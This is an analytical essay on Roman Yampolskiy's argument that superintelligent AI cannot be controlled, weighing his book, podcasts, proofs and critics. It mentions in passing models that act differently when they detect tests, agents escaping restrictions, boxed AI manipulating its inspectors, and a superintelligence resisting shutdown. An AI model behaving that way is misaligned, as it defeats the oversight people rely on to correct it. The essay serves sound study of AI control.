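# Roman Yampolskiy's Podcast Argument That Superintelligent AI Cannot Be Controlled

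## Yampolskiy, his book and his podcast appearances

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on cybersecurity and AI safety. He is best known for arguing that people could never keep control of a machine much more intelligent than they are, and so should never build one. He made the case at length in a 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, and has since repeated it in long interviews on popular podcasts, including Joe Rogan's.

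Yampolskiy uses several terms repeatedly. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work a person can do. Superintelligence is AI that is much more capable than any human in every domain. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. Alignment means making an AI system's aims match what people want, while control means people's lasting ability to direct, correct or stop the system. A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In 2024 Yampolskiy put his at 99.9% over the next hundred years.

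### From casino bots to impossibility

Born in Riga in 1979, Yampolskiy studied at the Rochester Institute of Technology and took his doctorate at the University at Buffalo in 2008. His thesis was on detecting intruders through behavioural biometrics, which identify people by habits such as how they play a game. On *Triggernometry*, a British politics and culture show, he said this work concerned the safety of online casinos, just as poker-playing bots were beginning to appear (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). The worry was that bots would collude and cheat human players. The bots kept improving, and detection did not always keep up. He describes his present view as the result of extending that contest "to human level and beyond".

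This background helps explain why Yampolskiy judges AI the way a security engineer would. Security engineers have to stop every attack because an attacker needs to succeed only once, and he likewise asks for an AI system that will never make a fatal mistake.

He joined the University of Louisville in 2008 and founded its Cyber Security Lab. Many accounts credit him with coining the term "AI safety" in a 2011 publication. His publisher calls him "one of the founders" of the field, which is easier to defend than the introduction he received from Nate Hagens, who hosts The Great Simplification, a podcast about energy, ecology and the economy. Hagens called him "the actual originator of that field", but others, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, were writing about the dangers of superintelligent machines a decade before the 2011 publication.

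In his early work, Yampolskiy looked for safeguards. Much of it concerned "boxing", or running an AI in a sealed virtual environment without internet access, where researchers can study its inputs and outputs. NBC News covered his views in March 2012 under the headline "Control dangerous AI before it controls us, one expert says". In 2018 he and Michaël Trazzi proposed giving potentially dangerous systems deliberate weaknesses, or "Achilles' heels", for example by barring an AI from reading or changing its own source code. He also urged researchers to list the ways an AI could go wrong, so that they could judge proposed safety mechanisms against the list.

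In September 2026 he told Hagens that it had taken him "almost a decade" to realise that he was not going to control "god-like super machines". He said he had gone through the tools that control would need, argued that each was impossible, and only then concluded that control itself was impossible. He now thinks common sense should have told him this at the start. Counting from 2011, he would have changed his mind around 2020. The dates of his other work fit this. He was still designing safeguards in 2018, and a main question in his podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Clearer Thinking's *Superintelligence and Consciousness* (2021), was whether anyone can control a superintelligence. He told Hagens that he now tries to publish further proofs for people whom the existing ones have not convinced.

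Yampolskiy may be telling the story with some hindsight. When Hagens raised a recent case of AI agents breaking out of their restrictions, Yampolskiy replied that he and his colleagues had predicted such escapes in 2012. Later in the same conversation he described boxing as a way to make AI "safer, not safe", and said that AI companies now do roughly what he and his colleagues first suggested. The second description fits the 2012 headline better, but the two are compatible. He thought boxing was flawed because anyone who inspects the system's output opens a channel through which it can manipulate them or find a weakness to exploit. That gave him reason to expect boxes to fail eventually, but not yet to give up on control altogether, and he went on proposing other safeguards for several years.

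### The book

Yampolskiy (2024) brings the separate arguments together in *AI Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, a 264-page book from the academic imprint Chapman & Hall. After an introduction, its chapters cover unpredictability, unexplainability and incomprehensibility, unverifiability, "unownability" and uncontrollability. They follow the order he described to Hagens, with the missing tools first and the general conclusion after them.

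Those five chapters contain the argument that podcast listeners have heard. The other seven cover a wider range of topics. Two are about pathways to danger and about accidents, and two more are about whether an AI could be a person or be conscious. Another is titled "Personal Universes". "Human ≠ AGI" is about whether humans are general intelligences, which he had discussed with Greenberg in 2021. The last chapter is about skepticism.

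The publisher's page has three endorsements. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who wrote *Life 3.0*, calls the book "captivating and thought-provoking", and James Barrat, who wrote *Our Final Invention*, calls it a must-read. Their praise is weak evidence that the arguments hold, because publishers choose endorsements to sell books and both men had already written their own books about advanced AI and its dangers. The third endorsement, from Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, is more informative. He writes that the book "catalogues wide bodies of research", which suggests it is more a survey of many results than a single proof. Though he admires the book, Arvan describes AI as "likely to become uncontrollable", which is a weaker claim than saying it cannot be controlled.

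The press also reported a weaker version of the claim, that there is no evidence AI can be controlled, which does not prove that it cannot be. *The Independent* ran an article on Yampolskiy on 12 February 2024 with the headline "There is no evidence that AI can be controlled, expert says", which contrasts with the NBC headline of twelve years before.

Yampolskiy told Hagens that people in his own profession respond to him in two ways. Some say his point is obvious because no software is perfectly safe. Others accept that the problem is hard but expect to use AI to make AI safe when the time comes. He gave a similar answer on *Triggernometry* when Francis Foster, one of the hosts, asked for the best reply that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, could make. Yampolskiy suggested that Altman could say AI will help with the research, or the problem will turn out to be easier than it looks. He does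 not consider any of these responses a counterargument, and he adds that some people "get paid really well to keep working on it". Yampolskiy has a stake in this dispute, and the second response deserves more consideration than he gives it.

### The interviews

Yampolskiy was giving podcast interviews well before the book. Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on Shoggoth, Scaling Laws, and Evidence for AI being Uncontrollable* (2024) was a return visit to the podcast of that nonprofit, which is concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Four months later, the Lex Fridman Podcast presented him to a broader audience as the author of a new book. The table lists his main appearances. The dates for Fridman, Rogan and *The Diary of a CEO* come from PodcastMentions' *Roman Yampolskiy*, an index of podcast guests. The other dates come from the shows or their transcripts, including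 VladTV's *AI Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity*.

| Date | Show | Kind of programme |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2021 | Clearer Thinking | Conversations about ideas |
| 2 February 2024 | Future of Life Institute podcast | Technology and catastrophic risk |
| 3 June 2024 | Lex Fridman Podcast | Long interviews, many on science and technology |
| 3 July 2025 | The Joe Rogan Experience | General talk |
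| 4 September 2025 | The Diary of a CEO | Business and self-improvement |
| 15 April 2026 | Triggernometry | Politics and culture |
| 26 June 2026 | VladTV | Hip-hop and entertainment |
| 1 September 2026 (recording) | The Great Simplification | Energy, ecology and the economy |

The audience changed a good deal over Yampolskiy's podcast appearances. Konstantin Kisin, the other host of *Triggernometry*, told him that the show's viewers are "just normal people going about their lives", and that superintelligence may seem distant to them.

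The share of time given to the technical argument also varied between shows. Going by the timestamps, which are a rough guide because talk wanders across headings, about 24 minutes of the roughly 90-minute Future of Life Institute episode went to whether people can explain, verify and control AI systems. The Fridman interview ran for well over two hours, but the sections headed "AI control" and "Verification" together took less than ten minutes. Much of the rest covered the risk of mass suffering, the loss of purpose when machines do all the work (which Yampolskiy calls "ikigai risk", from a Japanese word for a reason to live), whether the world is a simulation, aliens, and the meaning of life. Someone who knows the argument only from the bigger shows has probably heard its conclusion more often than the reasoning behind it.

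News coverage reduced his argument further, usually to a number. *Business Insider* put the 99.9% figure in the headline of its June 2024 article on the Fridman interview. In September 2025, within days of the *Diary of a CEO* episode, the same outlet and the Indian broadcaster NDTV ran headlines on another of his forecasts, that AI could leave 99% of workers without jobs by 2030.

Chris Williamson's *Modern Wisdom* does not belong on the list, because it has no 2024 episode with Yampolskiy. The show announced four million YouTube subscribers in January 2026, according to TuneIn's *Modern Wisdom*. PodcastMentions' *Modern Wisdom* catalogues the show from its start in February 2018 to episode 1070 in March 2026, missing only two episodes, both from 2018, and does not list him as a guest. He is also absent from the five October 2026 episodes on Podcast Insider's *Modern Wisdom*. Williamson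 has covered the subject with Stuart Russell in August 2021, Geoffrey Miller in July 2023, Nick Bostrom in June 2024 and Yudkowsky in October 2025.

### What changed in the message

The clearest change is in what he asks for. In March 2023 Yampolskiy signed an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. By September 2026 he was telling Hagens, "A pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban." According to VladTV's summary from June 2026, he favoured a moratorium on some superintelligence research until adequate safety measures exist. That wording is the site's, and it fits poorly with his view that adequate measures are impossible, so his recorded words are the better guide.

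He also has more examples to cite. On *Triggernometry* he talked about models that can tell when they are being tested and behave differently. He explains this as a kind of natural selection. Developers retrain or delete the models that fail their tests, so the remaining models are those that pass, whether they are safe or have merely learned how to pass. With Hagens he discussed an incident in which agents had broken out of their restrictions, which Hagens linked to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yampolskiy was most worried that people had taken months to notice, and he wondered what else they had missed.

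His figures in these conversations are imprecise. In The Great Simplification episode *Don’t Build Gods*, he told Hagens that thousands of agents had worked together for four months, but the episode notes refer to seven hundred agents on an unsanctioned message board. He also said that the US government had banned "a few models", while the notes describe an order suspending two. People round numbers when they talk, and neither slip affects his main point, but the interviews are a poor source for the details of any incident.

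Kisin quoted market odds of just over 52% that OpenAI would reach AGI by 2030. Yampolskiy called that date "somewhat conservative" and said AGI could be a year or two away.

Yampolskiy's central claim has hardly changed, and his illustrations of it have stayed similar. In 2024 he compared people controlling a superintelligence to an ant controlling the outcome of a football game going on around it. In 2026 he used a squirrel, which cannot plan against guns and traps because it has no idea that they exist. He told both Kisin and Hagens that nobody has published a working method of control, in a paper or a patent, and he recommended narrow AI to both as a way to get cures for diseases without the danger. He also compared safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine in both conversations. The comparison is a strong one, because the laws of physics rule out such machines no matter how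 much money or time engineers have.

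## What controlling a superintelligence would mean

In July 2020, at about the time his own account suggests he changed his mind, Yampolskiy set out the argument behind the interviews. His paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the basis for the book's central chapter, concludes that advanced AI "can't be fully controlled". The meaning of that conclusion depends heavily on the word "fully" and on how he defines control.

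Yampolskiy collected more than thirty definitions of the control problem from other writers and merged them into one question: how can people benefit from an intelligence greater than their own and still stay safely in charge of it? *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides this into a narrow problem, how people stay in control of an AI once it is superintelligent, and a wider one, how to make sure that such an AI turns out well for people. Yampolskiy wants both. A machine that ran the world well without people in charge would fail his test, and so would an obedient machine that carried out a disastrous order.

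He also chooses the hardest version of the problem. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), the journal version of the paper, concentrates on a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that people can fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and he leaves the cases in between to future work. Computer scientists often study the worst case because a method that works for it will also work for easier ones. But even if people can't control a self-improving superintelligence, they might still control a very capable system that can't modify itself. Yampolskiy answers that advancing technology will eventually force people to deal with the hardest case, but this is a forecast about what people will build, which no proof could establish.

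### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy distinguishes the kinds of control by imagining four ways a self-driving car could respond to a passenger who says, "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does | What the passenger still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | Whether, when and where to stop |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder | Whether to stop |
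| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop | The purpose of the stop, if the car guesses it correctly |
| Delegated | Waits for no command and stops at a gym, because a workout would do the passenger good | Nothing |

Explicit control gives the passenger the most say but the least protection. Yampolskiy compares it to a genie who grants three wishes that the wisher comes to regret. The person giving the orders may also be malicious. *Beyond Control*, a philosophy chapter, attributes the threat mainly to powerful people and organisations that control AI for their own ends, and rejects the idea that AI is inherently out of control. Yampolskiy worries both about people misusing AI and about AI being out of control.

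With implicit control, the car uses some common sense in carrying out the order. With aligned control, it relies on a model of the passenger, which may be wrong. For example, it might drive on to a rest stop ten miles away when the passenger has just seen an accident and wants to help.

Under delegated control, people give the AI no commands at all. Yampolskiy's main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal called coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown further together. Yampolskiy objects that those improved people would not be us. He labels present humanity H0 and the extrapolated version H10000000, and argues that an AI serving the second group would conflict with the first. It would have to impose unfamiliar values on people or change people until they held those values.

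Part of this objection seems too strong. Yampolskiy holds that an ideal adviser must have different values from ours, because otherwise it would be of little use. But people mostly go to advisers for knowledge. A doctor can share the patient's goal of getting well and still be useful, because the doctor knows which drug works.

The car example also leaves out whether the passenger can overrule the car. A passenger who can say "No, keep driving" after the car turns off for the rest stop still has a good deal of control, even though the car made the first decision. In Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), Yampolskiy said that being in control means humanity as a whole "can undo any changes which happen". An AI under any of the first three kinds of control might or might not allow that. For safety, being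 able to reverse a decision may matter more than how literally the machine takes an order.

### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy's proof concerns explicit control. Suppose an AI carries out every order its owner gives, and the owner says "Disobey!", meaning "do not carry out this order". If the AI carries out the order, then it has to not carry it out. If it does not carry out the order, it has done what the owner ordered, and so it has carried it out. Both options lead to a contradiction, so no AI can carry out every order that a person can put into words.

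Yampolskiy modelled the order "Disobey!" on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute. Obeying the order requires disobeying it. He distinguishes this from an order that is simply impossible, such as "draw a four-sided triangle". The contradiction arises only if the order refers to itself. If the owner means "disobey my next order", the AI can comply.

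The proof works, but it shows very little about superintelligence because it does not depend on how intelligent the AI is. It applies equally to a soldier, a butler or a simple program that accepts typed commands. A general could order a private to disobey, but that possibility does not make armies uncontrollable. A designer can also avoid the paradox easily by having the machine reject self-referential orders and ask for a different order. The orders that matter most for safety, such as "stop", "shut down" and "undo that", are not self-referential, so the paradox does not settle whether a machine could always obey them.

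Mathematicians went on proving theorems after Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, and Yampolskiy uses this to urge safety researchers not to give up. To turn the paradox into a result about safety, he would need to show that the same kind of contradiction arises among the orders people actually need to give.

Conflicting orders are perhaps the closest realistic case. An owner might say "ignore anyone who tells you to stop" in the morning and "stop" in the afternoon. This isn't a paradox, but the AI can't obey both orders, so either it or its designers have to decide which takes priority. That supports Yampolskiy's view that pure explicit control is a poor goal, but it doesn't exclude a rule that "stop" always takes priority.

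von Wendt and Ellen, in *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, summarised the paper for the online forum LessWrong, and the most prominent objection there was along these lines. The commenter thought the argument turned on unusual meanings of words. The commenter also complained that it dealt with two extremes, explicit and delegated control, and dismissed everything between them in a sentence. In that sentence Yampolskiy calls implicit and aligned control intermediates that trade control against safety "without guaranteeing either".

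This is a fair complaint. Bridges can fail by being too rigid or too flexible, but plenty between the two stand up. Yampolskiy says only that the middle offers no guarantee, which is much weaker than saying it must fail. In the 2020 paper he accepts that a balance between human control and machine autonomy could carry limited risk. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, his short popular version in Daily Philosophy, he calls such a balance "our best chance to protect our species", though he adds that humanity can then "either be protected or respected, but not both".

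### The argument in steps

The paper has stronger material than the paradox. Linda Linsefors, commenting on LessWrong, thought the summary there highlighted some of the paper's weakest material and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other academic fields. That survey supports a different argument, about the abilities that control requires. In *Future with AI*, his slides for Kentucky legislators, Yampolskiy (2023) listed five "tools for controllability": explainability, comprehensibility, predictability, verifiability and unambiguous communication. The argument, which also draws on his interviews, goes roughly as follows.

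1. To control an AI system, people need certain abilities. They have to understand its decisions, predict its behaviour, verify that it meets their requirements and give it instructions that it can't misread.
2. With a superintelligence, people could not fully attain any of these abilities.
3. So people could not fully control a superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence would keep learning, changing itself and dealing with hostile people, so control would have to last indefinitely.
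5. One failure could kill everyone, and nobody would get a second chance.
6. So anything less than full control is not good enough.
7. So people could not adequately control a superintelligence, and should not build one.

People may never be able to fully predict, explain and verify such a system, so it matters how much of each ability control requires. Lucas Perry, who hosted the 2021 interview, pointed out that adults give children simplified explanations and still look after them well. Yampolskiy agreed, but replied that the child is not in control. That is true of children, but a patient who doesn't understand surgery can still refuse an operation, and a government can dismiss a general whose plans no minister could have drawn up. Patients and governments keep control partly because they can consult other doctors and generals. With a superintelligence, the only equally capable advisers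 would be other AIs, so the comparison is only somewhat reassuring.

Yampolskiy also told Perry that each missing ability might not matter much on its own, and that the problem is that so many are missing together. This changes the argument, because if control strictly requires prediction, losing prediction is enough to end control, however many other abilities are missing. A long list matters if each weakened ability makes control harder, but it is then evidence that control would be seriously difficult, not that it would be impossible.

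*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) breaks down the version of the argument that Yampolskiy gave Lex Fridman. The researchers used several language models to extract chains of reasoning from Fridman's interviews about AI, and they list eight premises behind Yampolskiy's conclusion that control is unsolvable in the long run. They added one premise he never stated, that nobody has kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely, because the rest of his argument needs it.

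Koçak and colleagues describe Yampolskiy's case as a single nested argument, whose premises jointly support its conclusion. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, reaches the opposite conclusion by three parallel routes. Yampolskiy's case is therefore easier to attack, though not necessarily wrong, because refuting one essential premise defeats the whole argument, while LeCun would still have two routes if one failed. Koçak and colleagues do not judge whether either man's premises are true. They found that both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. The two disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures, which are questions that bear on the fifth step.

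### Perpetual motion and the burden of proof

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman asks how likely superintelligent AI is to destroy civilisation within a hundred years. Yampolskiy begins his answer by comparing control of superintelligence to building "a perpetual safety machine", by which he means the most complex software ever written, with no bugs on the first try and none for a century or more afterwards. He accepts that defenders could "keep up for a while", but claims they can't do so indefinitely because the gap in ability eventually becomes too big.

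The comparison therefore implies that control has to last forever and that something like a law of nature forbids this, as physics forbids perpetual motion. The comparison holds only if AI safety has such a law.

The paper draws on control theory, including remarks on perpetual motion by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. It also cites the Good Regulator Theorem, which holds that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Yampolskiy adds that people can't model a superintelligence, and concludes that they can't regulate one. But a regulator often needs only a crude model. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable by tracking the temperature, without representing the movement of the air. The theorem leaves open whether people could control a superintelligence by tracking a few of its important features. Koçak and colleagues classify the perpetual motion comparison as a definitional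 premise, which seems right. The comparison expresses how Yampolskiy sees the problem, and someone who sees it differently has no reason to accept it.

He also argues that anyone who says control is possible bears the burden of proof, and should ideally meet it by producing a working method. He writes that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the problem is solvable in principle. He adds that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it. This overstates the custom, since researchers spend years on problems without knowing whether they are solvable.

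Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky making the opposite point. Calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone could ever think of, so one counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky also distinguished between "impossible" meaning mathematically proven from stated axioms and "impossible" meaning "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy says he is aiming for the mathematical kind. If so, he also has a burden of proof, and he can't meet it by pointing out that no one has published a solution.

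His position is more persuasive as a rule for deciding what to build. Regulators require a drug company to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, and critics don't have to prove that no dose could ever be safe. Under the same rule, companies would have to wait to build superintelligence until they could show it was safe, even if control were possible.

### Three claims about control

Yampolskiy moves between three claims that are easy to confuse. The most modest is that nobody currently knows how to control a superintelligence. The next is that perfect control is impossible, so no method could guarantee that the machine does what people want. The strongest is that adequate control is impossible, so no method could reduce the risk to a level people could reasonably accept.

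The paper makes three different claims about control. Yampolskiy writes that no one has a control mechanism that would scale to superintelligence, a claim about present knowledge. In the abstract, he rules out only full control. Elsewhere he writes that no possible design for superintelligence is safe, and he means this as a permanent limit.

The claim about perfect control is the easiest to defend. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider argues for it, defining complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. By that standard, people have never completely controlled a ship or a civil service. The claim about present knowledge also has good support. OpenAI said in July 2023 that it had no solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI. Neither claim implies that adequate control is impossible, which Yampolskiy needs to show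 to argue that superintelligence should never be built.

A person can be almost as alarmed as Yampolskiy without accepting his strongest claim. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has spent two decades on the technical problem of aligning superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem* predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current understanding or methods. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if there is no aggressive policy response.

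They argue that developers train neural networks but can't directly install a chosen goal, so a superintelligence would probably end up with goals nobody intended. It would then have reason to prevent people from changing those goals or switching it off, because either would stop it from achieving them. This is a far better reason to worry about the order "stop" than the disobedience paradox is, because the machine could obey without contradiction but would have a motive not to.

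MIRI nevertheless expects that there are, in principle, ways to build AI without these defects. It thinks finding them might take several generations of researchers, and it wants progress towards superintelligence to stop until someone can make it alignable. For the next few years, this recommendation is much the same as Yampolskiy's. If alignment research succeeded, MIRI could support building superintelligence, but Yampolskiy would still oppose it. His claim is harder to establish, but if it is true, no further research can make superintelligence controllable.

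### Is "safer" good enough?

People already rely on many things they control imperfectly. Aircraft crash, banks lose money to fraud, and surgeons make mistakes. Perry raised a version of this objection with Yampolskiy in 2021. He said an impossibility result might show only that nobody can be 100% certain what an AI will do, and that very high certainty could be enough.

Yampolskiy replied that ordinary standards assume people can recover from failures. If hackers steal a credit card number, the bank issues a new card. A superintelligence could make so many decisions that even rare failures would soon happen, and one of them might kill everyone. In the journal paper he writes that for possible existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety". This reply takes his argument from its fifth step, about perfect control, to its sixth, about adequate control.

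The reply is persuasive, because aviation became safe partly by investigating crashes, and nobody could investigate an extinction. But it assumes that a failure of control would probably be fatal. Fridman questioned this in 2024, calling it "a big leap" from an AI doing something unintended to an AI killing billions of people. Yampolskiy answered that the damage is proportionate to a system's capabilities. That explains why the worst possible failure gets worse as AI improves, but it doesn't show that many failures would be that bad, or that people could never notice and correct smaller ones first.

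He is also less absolute about partial safety than that line in the journal suggests. In the passages that von Wendt and Ellen took from the paper, he says that people may never reach 100% safe AI but can make it safer in proportion to their efforts, "which is a lot better than doing nothing". The two statements are consistent if he thinks that safety work is worth doing because companies will build these systems anyway, but that it could never make building a superintelligence reasonable.

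## Why he says prediction, explanation and verification fail

Yampolskiy thinks people could control a superintelligence only if they could fully predict it, understand its reasons and verify that it meets a requirement. He has written separate papers arguing that they could never do any of these.

In *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), Yampolskiy and Mario Brcic of the University of Zagreb collected these results and dozens of others from fields such as logic, physics and economics, and marked which ones have been proved. They are cautious about most of Yampolskiy's own results.

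| Claim | Proven? | Reservation in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Yes, but not rigorously | The proof never defines "superhuman" |
| Unexplainability | No | The argument treats an explanation as a proof |
| Incomprehensibility | Not in Yampolskiy's version | The argument defines understanding only vaguely |
| Unverifiability | Yes | None |
| Uncontrollability | Yes, but not rigorously | The proof covers only "degenerate conditions" |

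The last row refers to the "Disobey!" paradox, which Brcic and Yampolskiy agree would rule out even a person's control over himself. They also note that the Good Regulator Theorem applies only to optimal regulators.

### Predicting the moves and predicting the result

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy argues by contradiction that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. He used the same proof in *On Controllability of AI*.

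This rules out predicting every decision precisely, but people could still predict some of them. A child could predict that a superintelligence that wanted to answer correctly would say seven times eight is 56. It is also doubtful that anyone who can predict a decision must be able to make it themselves. If a chess program always plays the same move in the same position, someone with a copy can find its next move by running the copy, without getting any better at chess. Yampolskiy could fairly reply that the copy is doing the predicting, and that running a copy of a superintelligence may be as dangerous as running the original.

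Chess is one of Yampolskiy's own examples. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which move it would play on each turn. They could predict only that it would try to win. Similarly, a novice playing a modern chess engine can't predict its moves but can predict, with near certainty, that it will win. Yampolskiy accepts that a less intelligent player can predict the result without predicting the moves, and quotes Yudkowsky's remark that intelligence combines unpredictable actions with predictable outcomes.

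The novice can make this prediction because he knows what the engine is trying to do and which moves the rules allow. People might not know either of these things about a superintelligence. Its designers may be able to state its goal only vaguely; Yampolskiy's example is "make the world better". The route to the goal also matters much more outside chess. In chess, one checkmate is as good as another, and nobody gets hurt on the way. In the real world, Yampolskiy argues, most paths to a desirable result are themselves undesirable and unsafe. An AI might end a disease but do something terrible in the process. This seems to me the best reason to care about individual moves, and it doesn't depend on the proof.

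Yampolskiy also quotes several people who disagree with him. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought people could predict a good deal about a world with superintelligence, because its creators' values would shape it and competition would make some behaviour economically rational. The physicist Michael Nielsen called it "ridiculous" to deny that useful predictions were possible, and suggested starting with whatever the laws of physics exclude. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some physical processes are predictable on a large scale even though nobody can work out the details without simulating every step.

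Yampolskiy accepts that people can make some predictions about the systems they design, and so can make them safer, though never 100% safe. He also predicts that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals, whatever their final goals are. His warnings rely on predictions of this kind. If nobody could predict anything about a superintelligence, ignorance might still be a reason for caution, but nobody could say that disaster was likely. Brcic and Yampolskiy ask how much predictability, short of perfection, would be enough, but do not answer.

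### Explaining a decision

The novice's prediction depends on knowing the engine's goal, so people would be much safer if they could find out what an AI is aiming at and why it makes its decisions. Yampolskiy (2019) claims in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that for some decisions of an advanced AI, no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He also claims that for some decisions, no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation.

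His main example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. A full explanation would list all hundred facts and all the network's weights, the numbers that determine how much each fact counts, but nobody would learn much from it. A short explanation might mention only the two most important facts. But the other 98 also contributed, and a decision based on those two alone might have been different. Large networks have billions of weights, which makes the problem far worse.

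He supports this with an argument from data compression. He says an explanation has to be simpler than the whole model while keeping everything relevant to the decision, which makes it a kind of lossless compression. No method can losslessly compress everything. For example, there are eight three-digit binary strings but only six shorter ones, so at least two of the eight can't have a shorter code of their own. He concludes that some decisions will have no shorter explanation.

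The counting is correct, but it doesn't show that the decisions people care about are incompressible. Strings that resist compression mostly have no pattern, whereas a network is useful because it has learned patterns. Yampolskiy also treats an incomplete explanation as an inaccurate one. Suppose a bank uses a network to assess loans and tells a rejected applicant that it would have approved him if he had earned $10,000 more. This explanation can be true even though it leaves out almost everything the network did, and the bank can check it by running the application again with the higher income.

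Yampolskiy writes that a superintelligent chess program could explain why it gave up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. A player who would never have found the sacrifice could follow the explanation and confirm that it was right. But he argues that other explanations would be too long or too complex for anyone to follow, and that a superintelligence would have to simplify them, as adults do for children.

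Yampolskiy considers an AI that makes only decisions it can explain, and objects that its decisions would then not be the best available. But people could choose to accept worse decisions in exchange for explanations. A hospital might prefer a slightly less accurate system whose diagnoses its doctors could check. Yampolskiy himself wants people to give up superintelligence for narrow AI, which would sacrifice much more capability for safety.

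Brcic and Yampolskiy add that several simple explanations can fit the same decision, and a person who sees only the decision and the explanation can't tell which one is true. So an AI's own account of its reasons is weak evidence, and people need some independent way to look inside the AI.

Interpretability researchers try to explain neural networks by studying what happens inside them, and their recent work supports part of Yampolskiy's claim. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding how its models work. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" in 2025, according to Smith and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey also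 gives urgency as a reason for the change at Anthropic. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less by reading what they write.

However, the partial tools are already useful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that uses two language models. The first takes a long list of numbers representing a snapshot of another model's internal activity and turns it into a short text. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the text alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the text has to carry information about the numbers.

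This is almost exactly the compression problem that Yampolskiy described, and the text does lose information, as he would expect. It still helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. The researchers had to confirm their findings by other methods, because the tool's training rewards good reconstructions and doesn't directly reward true explanations. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now bases some of its monitors for models in use on tools that turn internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

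Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that about 90% of neuron responses in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. He counts each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He calls his view a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. Even if they are right, knowing what each neuron does is still far from knowing why the network made a decision.

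People may not need a complete explanation of an AI system to monitor it. A smoke detector is useful even though it doesn't show how a fire started. But it has to go off when there is a fire, and nobody knows whether today's monitoring tools would detect danger that reliably in a superintelligence.

### Checking all programs and checking one

Verification could in principle offer more than monitoring, because a proof covers every case rather than only those someone tests. Yampolskiy begins his argument against verification with a result Alan Turing published in the 1930s.

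The halting problem is to write a checker that can take any program, with its input, and always work out correctly whether it will finish or run forever. Turing showed that no such checker can exist. If it did, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the answer. The program would run forever if the answer was "finishes" and finish if the answer was "runs forever", so the checker would be wrong either way.

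In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. Under Rice's theorem, no checker can decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a programmer can write a program that runs a harmless calculation and then deletes a file. The program deletes the file only if the calculation finishes, so a checker that could always tell whether a program deletes a file would also solve the halting problem. The same reasoning applies to whether a program harms people, so no general method can recognise every harmful program in advance. Brcic and Yampolskiy list this result as "uncontainability".

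Both theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but not a proof about a particular program. For example, a program that only prints "hello" will obviously finish and delete no files. A checker can also answer "can't tell" instead of yes or no, and engineers can refuse to run any program that gets that answer. They would reject some safe programs, but a company that wants to build one safe AI needs a proof about only that one, and it can design the system to make the proof easier to find.

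Yampolskiy makes two further points that are harder to answer. His first is that a program used to check a proof must itself be checked for bugs, and so must any second program used to check the first. A checker can't simply prove itself reliable, because under Löb's theorem a consistent formal system can't, in general, prove its own soundness. His second point is that a proof about a program applies to that program as it stands. A system that rewrites its own code becomes a different program, and the old proof may no longer apply.

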